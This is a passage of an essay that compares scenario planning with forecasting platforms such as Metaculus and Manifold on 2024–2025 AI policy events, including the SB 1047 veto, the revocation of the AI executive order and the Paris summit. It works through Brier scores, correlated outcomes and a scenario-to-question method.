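Both methods ought to beat rules that anyone could apply in a minute.

| Rule | Veto | Revocation | Less safety in Paris | US refusal | UK refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy continues | Right | Wrong | Depends on whose policy | Wrong | Wrong |
| Candidates keep their pledges | No answer | Right, if Trump won | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Governors sign most bills | Wrong | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |

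The first rule gets the veto right because the veto left California's law as it was. For the Paris summit, the rule is right if applied to France's policy but wrong if applied to the policy of the earlier summits. In a July 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Pouget pointed out that France had resisted the British and American focus on the most advanced models, and had almost caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken its restrictions on powerful AI. Someone who knew this could have expected a different kind of summit well before the agenda was final.

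After Trump won, the pledge rule was as accurate about the order as the experts were. It was more accurate than Mintz (2024), whose lawyers still thought nine days after the election that he might keep the order's national security provisions.

The comparison is closer for forecasts made before the election. A forecaster who gave Trump a 50% chance of winning and a 95% chance of keeping his promise would have put revocation at 47.5%, for a Brier score of 0.28, against 0.16 for Metaculus' 60%. The Metaculus users may have given Trump higher odds, or they may have allowed for another president amending the order. Only giving Trump higher odds would have been foresight about what happened.

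Metaculus' advantage on SB 1047 is more convincing. A forecast based on the rule that governors sign most bills scores 0.72, four times as bad as the average Metaculus forecast. Forecasters beat it by noticing that this bill was unusual.

The three rules gave contradictory forecasts for both the bill and the order. Choosing the rule that fits each event afterwards produces a perfect record, but it isn't evidence that the rules can predict anything. For the order, though, forecasters had a reason to prefer the pledge rule in advance, because Trump needed only a signature to keep that promise.

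### Two outcomes from one election

The revocation and the American refusal in Paris depended on the same election, so predicting both should not count as two independent successes. The Biden administration had helped shape the Paris text, but Trump's vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". According to a report in The Times cited in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Americans under Trump insisted that the text leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations.

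Suppose Trump had a 50% chance of winning. If he won, he would revoke the order with a probability of 95% and his officials would refuse to sign in Paris with a probability of 70%. If he lost, neither would happen. The separate forecasts are then 47.5% and 35%. Multiplying them gives a 17% chance of both, but the true figure is twice that:

0.5 × 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.33

A second forecaster might agree with the first about everything except Trump's chance of winning, which she puts at 60%. Her forecasts would then be 57% and 42%, and she would beat the first forecaster on both questions because of that one disagreement. Her two better scores should not count as two pieces of evidence about her judgment of AI policy.

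It is harder to tell whether Britain's refusal to sign depended on who won the US election. Britain gave different reasons from Washington's, but it might well have signed if the Americans had. Only the veto and France's choice of agenda clearly did not depend on the result.

The election also left half of each forecast untested, because predictions about AI policy under a Harris administration can't be scored. Manifold's market on her AI plans ended without a result for the same reason.

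### The planners' reply and the forecasters' answer

Scenario planners would object to most of this comparison. The method became famous in business through Shell, where Pierre Wack and Ted Newland developed it around the oil crises of the 1970s. A 2013 Harvard Business Review article argued that Shell's kind of planning was never really about predicting the future. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer*, a profile of Wack, he believed scenarios help only when they change what decision makers assume about how the world works. He was scornful of scenarios that just put a range of numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as the oil price in ten years. By this standard, a planner can succeed even if none of the scenarios comes true.

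Forecasters reply that a story can change assumptions for the worse. Scoblic and Tetlock point out that every added detail makes a story less likely but often more convincing. People may think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, though it can't be. Forecasters also complain that there is no consistent evidence that scenario planning works. GO-Science could look for such evidence by asking officials what they assume before a workshop and again a few months later.

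The planners' reply is good, but it doesn't defend the AI scenarios here. The scenario studies didn't challenge the assumption that most needed challenging in early 2024, which was that rules already in force would stay in force. The Metaculus question challenged it in its title. Whatever the probability beside it, the question gave anyone who saw it that January a reason to rethink that assumption, which is what Wack wanted from a scenario.

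### Turning scenarios into questions

Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with forecasts. In their method, planners write scenarios for the distant future and, for each one, a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would suggest whether it is emerging. Forecasters give probabilities for the answers, and planners revise the scenarios as the probabilities change and the questions resolve.

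Their example starts from four scenarios for China in 2050 from RAND, an American research organisation. Early signs of a "Triumphant China" might include Chinese control of a disputed island by the end of 2020, or growth above 10% in 2023. Any single answer would be weak evidence about which future is coming, so the questions should cover different subjects. Each question must also pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer it without asking what it means.

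Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reported hopes that the method would keep governments from being caught off guard by rare events. It can do so only if a scenario includes the event or something like it. GO-Science's five futures would have produced questions about chips, open models and claims of AGI, but none about repeal. The planner has to fill that gap before the forecasting can help. An article for MIT Sloan Management Review recommends finding the users' "ghost scenario", the future they already take for granted, and writing scenarios that contradict it. For the AI company in January 2024, the ghost scenario was that the reporting duties would last.

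Two things could decide whether they did, and they give four futures:

| | The next president keeps the order | The next president revokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress puts the duties into law | Duties are secure | Duties outlive the order |
| Congress does not | Duties depend on the order | Duties disappear |

A small cluster of questions for the last of these might have been:

| Question | Deadline | Answer |
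|---|---|---|
| Will the Republican platform promise to repeal the order? | 31 July 2024 | Yes |
| Will Trump win the election? | November 2024 | Yes |
| Will Congress put the reporting duties into law? | 31 December 2024 | No |
| Will the president revoke the order? | 1 May 2025 | Yes |

"Will Trump turn against AI safety?" is too vague to pass the clairvoyance test. Manifold's market on the AI Safety Institute nearly failed it too. The original question was whether Trump would shut the institute down, but the market's creator changed it to whether anyone would announce a shutdown, because proving that Trump was responsible could be contentious. Another candidate, *If Trump wins, will the US AI Safety Institute receive an increase* (2024), concerned the institute's funding for 2026 and stood at 30% with 13 traders. It would have resolved long after Trump's first day, though a falling price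 could still have served as a warning.

The numbers below are illustrative. In January, the forecaster gives Trump a 50% chance of winning, an 80% chance of revoking the order by May 2025 if he does, and Harris or Biden a 2% chance. That makes 41% overall. Suppose the platform would include the promise 80% of the time if Trump would really go through with it, but only 30% of the time if he wouldn't. After the promise appears in July, the chance that he revokes the order if he wins becomes

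(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.91

and the overall forecast rises to 47%. If the platform had left the promise out, the forecast would have dropped to 28%, a move of 13 points instead of 6. Scoblic and Tetlock say that the most informative questions are often those that could prove a scenario wrong, and this one behaves that way. Then Trump wins, and the forecast jumps to 91%.

For most of 2024, then, the company would have learned little more about repeal from the cluster than from the election odds. The cluster is more useful for distinguishing between the two rows of the first table, since the company cared about the reporting duties rather than the order itself. Before the election, Metaculus had a question on almost exactly this issue, whether equivalent reporting duties would be in place at the end of 2025 if Trump won.
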